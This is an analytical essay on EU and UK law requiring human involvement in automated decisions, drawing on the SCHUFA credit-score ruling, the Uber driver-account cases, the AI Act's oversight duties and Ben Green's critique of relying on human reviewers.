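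The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to people like OQ because it would have made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score.

The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. This matters because most people who receive a wrong decision never contest it.

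After this judgment, whether a bank clerk is involved matters less than how much the outcome depends on the software. But the judges didn't say how much a bank must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. If a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, its staff may have followed the score blindly, or they may have examined every file and usually reached the same conclusion. A court couldn't tell which from the refusal rate alone, so it would have to find out what the staff looked at.

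According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had determined the decision to refuse OQ a loan, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA met the exception's conditions. The CJEU did not itself rule that SCHUFA had broken the law. The Wiesbaden judges had already doubted that German law authorised the scoring, because that law regulates how businesses use scores but not how agencies produce them.

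### Uber's two reviewers

In the SCHUFA case, the humans worked for the bank. Uber permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and claimed, in the dispute that followed, that its own employees had decided each case. Uber's software uses dozens of rules to look for suspicious behaviour. The company said a specialised team then investigated the facts, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, a Dutch court accepted this as meaningful human intervention in 2021.

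In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions. The judges also saw no evidence that anyone at Uber had contacted these drivers or let them respond. The barrister Turner (2023) quotes their finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

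The first court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had worked in each case. The second approach is better at exposing rubber-stamping, and it places the burden on the company, which has the records. An interview is imperfect evidence of review. An employee might interview the driver after making up their mind, and one who spends an hour on the trip data without calling the driver might be more careful. But an interview can provide information that the software lacks, such as a road closure that explains a strange detour.

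In linked cases decided the same day, drivers asked Uber and its rival Ola how their software matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. The appeal court granted most of these requests, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023). The companies had to disclose which factors the software considered and roughly how much each counted, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. They could not withhold everything as a trade secret. In October 2023 a court ruled that Uber had failed to comply, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions.

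The court limited this right to decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can also be crucial when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's data protection authority granted an explanation in such a case in 2020. The Amsterdam interpretation gives companies another reason to add a human, because this may let them keep their software secret. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act closes part of this gap by letting people demand an explanation of the software's role in many high-stakes decisions, even if a human made the final one.

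### Suspensions, dismissals and ride offers

Uber's software also blocked some drivers' accounts without any human involvement. It temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for this in August 2026, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. The Dutch authority considered even temporary blocks significant, because drivers can't earn money through Uber while blocked.

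Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far and that Uber plans to appeal. If a proper review takes twenty minutes and costs 10 euros, the same money would have paid for more than 80 million reviews. A fine of that size can outweigh the savings from leaving people out of decisions, but it came six years after an association representing more than 170 drivers complained to CNIL.

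For platform work, EU law now goes further than Article 22. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Platforms must also give the people who oversee their software the training and authority to override it, and may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. Without that protection, a trained reviewer might see a mistake but leave it uncorrected for fear of a manager's reaction.

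The directive makes urgent cases harder to handle. If software detects a likely fraud at three in the morning, the platform needs someone on duty to suspend the account. An automatic block for a few hours, followed by a prompt review, might protect customers with little harm to an honest driver, but the directive does not allow it. The directive also does not define how much a human must do to "take" a decision, so courts may have to examine symbolic reviews again.

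Human approval is even harder to apply to the small decisions that determine a driver's income, because a reviewer can't consider each ride offer while a passenger waits. In a collective claim published in 2026 by Rechtspraak, the website of the Dutch courts, WIE International argues that Uber's automated fares and ride offers break Article 22. If the claim succeeds, Uber will probably need to rely on one of the exceptions, with a right to contest decisions afterwards.

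### The overseer under Article 14

Unlike the GDPR, Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its results, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and visa applications.

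*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the human's role under the two laws to a gate and a switch. People commonly read Article 22 as requiring a gate, a human without whom there is no decision (a human in the loop). The overseer in Article 14 is more like a switch, because the system can run without them but they can change its course (a human on the loop).

A lender can comply with either the AI Act or the GDPR and still break the other. Suppose its software refuses applicants immediately while a well-trained supervisor watches the results and can halt the system. This may be good oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, but each refusal is still solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a clerk instead decides every case, using the score as one piece of evidence, the lender may avoid Article 22. It still has not met its duties under the AI Act if nobody has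 taught the clerk what the score means.

When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 also requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 14's requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little. Many participants in the space capsule experiment followed the wrong diagnosis despite an explicit warning. A developer could meet the requirement with an on-screen warning, and reviewers could read it and still miss errors.

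These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that they were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas of use. Another group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. The human oversight requirement is unchanged. Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only postponed the problem. Those who want stronger protection object to the delay because applicants must wait longer for overseers who understand the software.

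### Britain's move from prohibition to safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally let software make significant decisions if they tell people about the decision, let them respond, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

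The act also writes the regulators' guidance into law. A decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A five-second click should therefore not count as meaningful involvement. Ministers can further specify what does and doesn't count, which could make the standard clearer but could also let them lower it without a new act of Parliament.

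The argument for this reform is that a general prohibition makes organisations pay for human involvement whether or not it improves decisions. For the hypothetical lender, reviewing every refusal takes over forty times as many hours as hearing complaints. If the software is very accurate, reviewers may introduce more errors than they correct. An organisation that can lawfully automate also has less reason to employ someone just to click "confirm".

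The objection to safeguards of this kind is that they help only people who use them. In the example, the complaints procedure leaves at least 4,750 wrong refusals in place. It would correct as many as the ten-minute review only if 60% of the wrongly refused applicants contested the decision and won. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its batch denials. Green adds that many people lack the knowledge or means to request a review, and that the harm has already happened by the time anyone requests one.

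When human review comes only after a complaint, the harm depends on what people lose while they wait. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar order for online posts, and a platform can restore a harmless video within days. A family wrongly refused a benefit may have missed its rent by then. Individual complaints are also a poor remedy for a faulty rule, as Robodebt showed.

The European Commission proposed a more limited loosening of Article 22 in November 2025, separately from the changes to the AI Act. A company that relies on the contract exception has to show that automating the decision is necessary. Under the proposal, it could use the exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would make it much easier to automate refusals at a lender that has enough staff to review applications, though applicants would keep the right to human intervention.

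### Green's case against relying on overseers

All these rules assume that a person with enough time, training and authority will catch the software's mistakes. Green, who also ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, examined 41 laws and policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of the three approaches.

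A symbolic reviewer offers little protection, but reviewers with real discretion also tend to follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions have often overruled recommendations to release defendants and have treated black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Explanations of a system's recommendations do not reliably help, and in some studies they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

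Green sees a deeper problem in the review task itself. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its errors, which can be harder than making the original prediction.

Trying to prove that oversight is real can also make decisions worse. Some official guidance warns that if reviewers agree with the software too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong, and an agency expects its staff to override 100 of the 1,000. Even reviewers who find all 50 errors must then reverse 50 correct decisions to reach the target. The agency can cite a 10% override rate as evidence of oversight, but it still has 50 wrong decisions, as many as before the review.

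The second part of Green's argument is that a formal reviewer makes it easier for the people who chose a system to avoid responsibility. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators. The investigators should have checked the match, but their superiors had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

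The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Participants in Green and Chen's risk-score experiment had almost no information that the algorithm lacked. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Wang and colleagues found that explanations helped loan evaluators. These cases count against treating oversight as hopeless, though they don't show that it usually works.

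### Proving that a system deserves to be used

Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify a high-stakes system before using it. The agency first asks whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software is. Green does not propose removing the reviewers.

For other uses, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how reliable the algorithm is. If the decision follows fixed rules and tests show the algorithm is reliable, software can do most or all of the work. If the decision requires judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should decide unless research shows the algorithm improves their decisions.

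Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants staff to oversee the software would also have to test whether they can. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, then testing the professionals who will use the system, and monitoring them after the launch. The agency would have to publish its evidence and get the plan approved by the public or an elected body before using the software. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only after the city council has discussed it in public and agreed.

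Such a procedure might have stopped Robodebt, because a public description of income averaging would have let welfare organisations object before the first letters went out. But the procedure takes time, and delay is harmful if the new system would make fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces. A published assessment also does not guarantee honest evidence if departments assess themselves, as they do in Canada.

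### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues agree that a human's presence alone protects nobody, and propose four conditions under which human oversight would. Overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on what they know, and the right intentions. Uber's reviewers apparently had the power to keep an account open, but the company could not show that they had used any information beyond the software's alert.

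Baum and Laux also argue that overseers need the capacity, information and authority to intervene effectively, and they add that how overseers form their judgement matters. A reviewer who sees the case only through the software's summary can't provide an independent check, whatever their formal power. This supports letting people make a preliminary decision before consulting the software, as some radiologists do. Green also considers this method promising.

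Baum and Laux also warn that the same person may have to do two different jobs. A clerk who approves loans helps produce decisions, while an overseer is supposed to notice when the process goes wrong. Someone who has approved 200 files based on a score may be especially unlikely to suspect that the score is wrong. Baum and Laux call for system designs that address this conflict. A lender could, for example, assign oversight to someone who doesn't handle applications.

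People can oversee software by setting limits before it makes any decisions and revising them as they see how it behaves, which Baum and Laux call "anticipatory" oversight. That may be the only practical kind for ride offers, where nobody has time to intervene. A platform could set a minimum fare, for instance, and adjust it after checking a month of results. Such limits don't help a driver whose case nobody foresaw, so the platform would still need someone to hear complaints.

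The remaining disagreement with Green is largely about the burden of proof. An organisation can meet a list of conditions on paper, such as trained reviewers, a clear screen and written authority to override, while its reviewers still miss most errors. Green would presume that oversight doesn't work until a test shows that it does. The test can be small. If a lender adds 200 known errors to its reviewers' ordinary work and they catch 120, their catch rate is 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. At ten minutes per case, this takes about 33 hours. The AI Act's oversight duties apply from December 2027, so a lender has until then to run the test.
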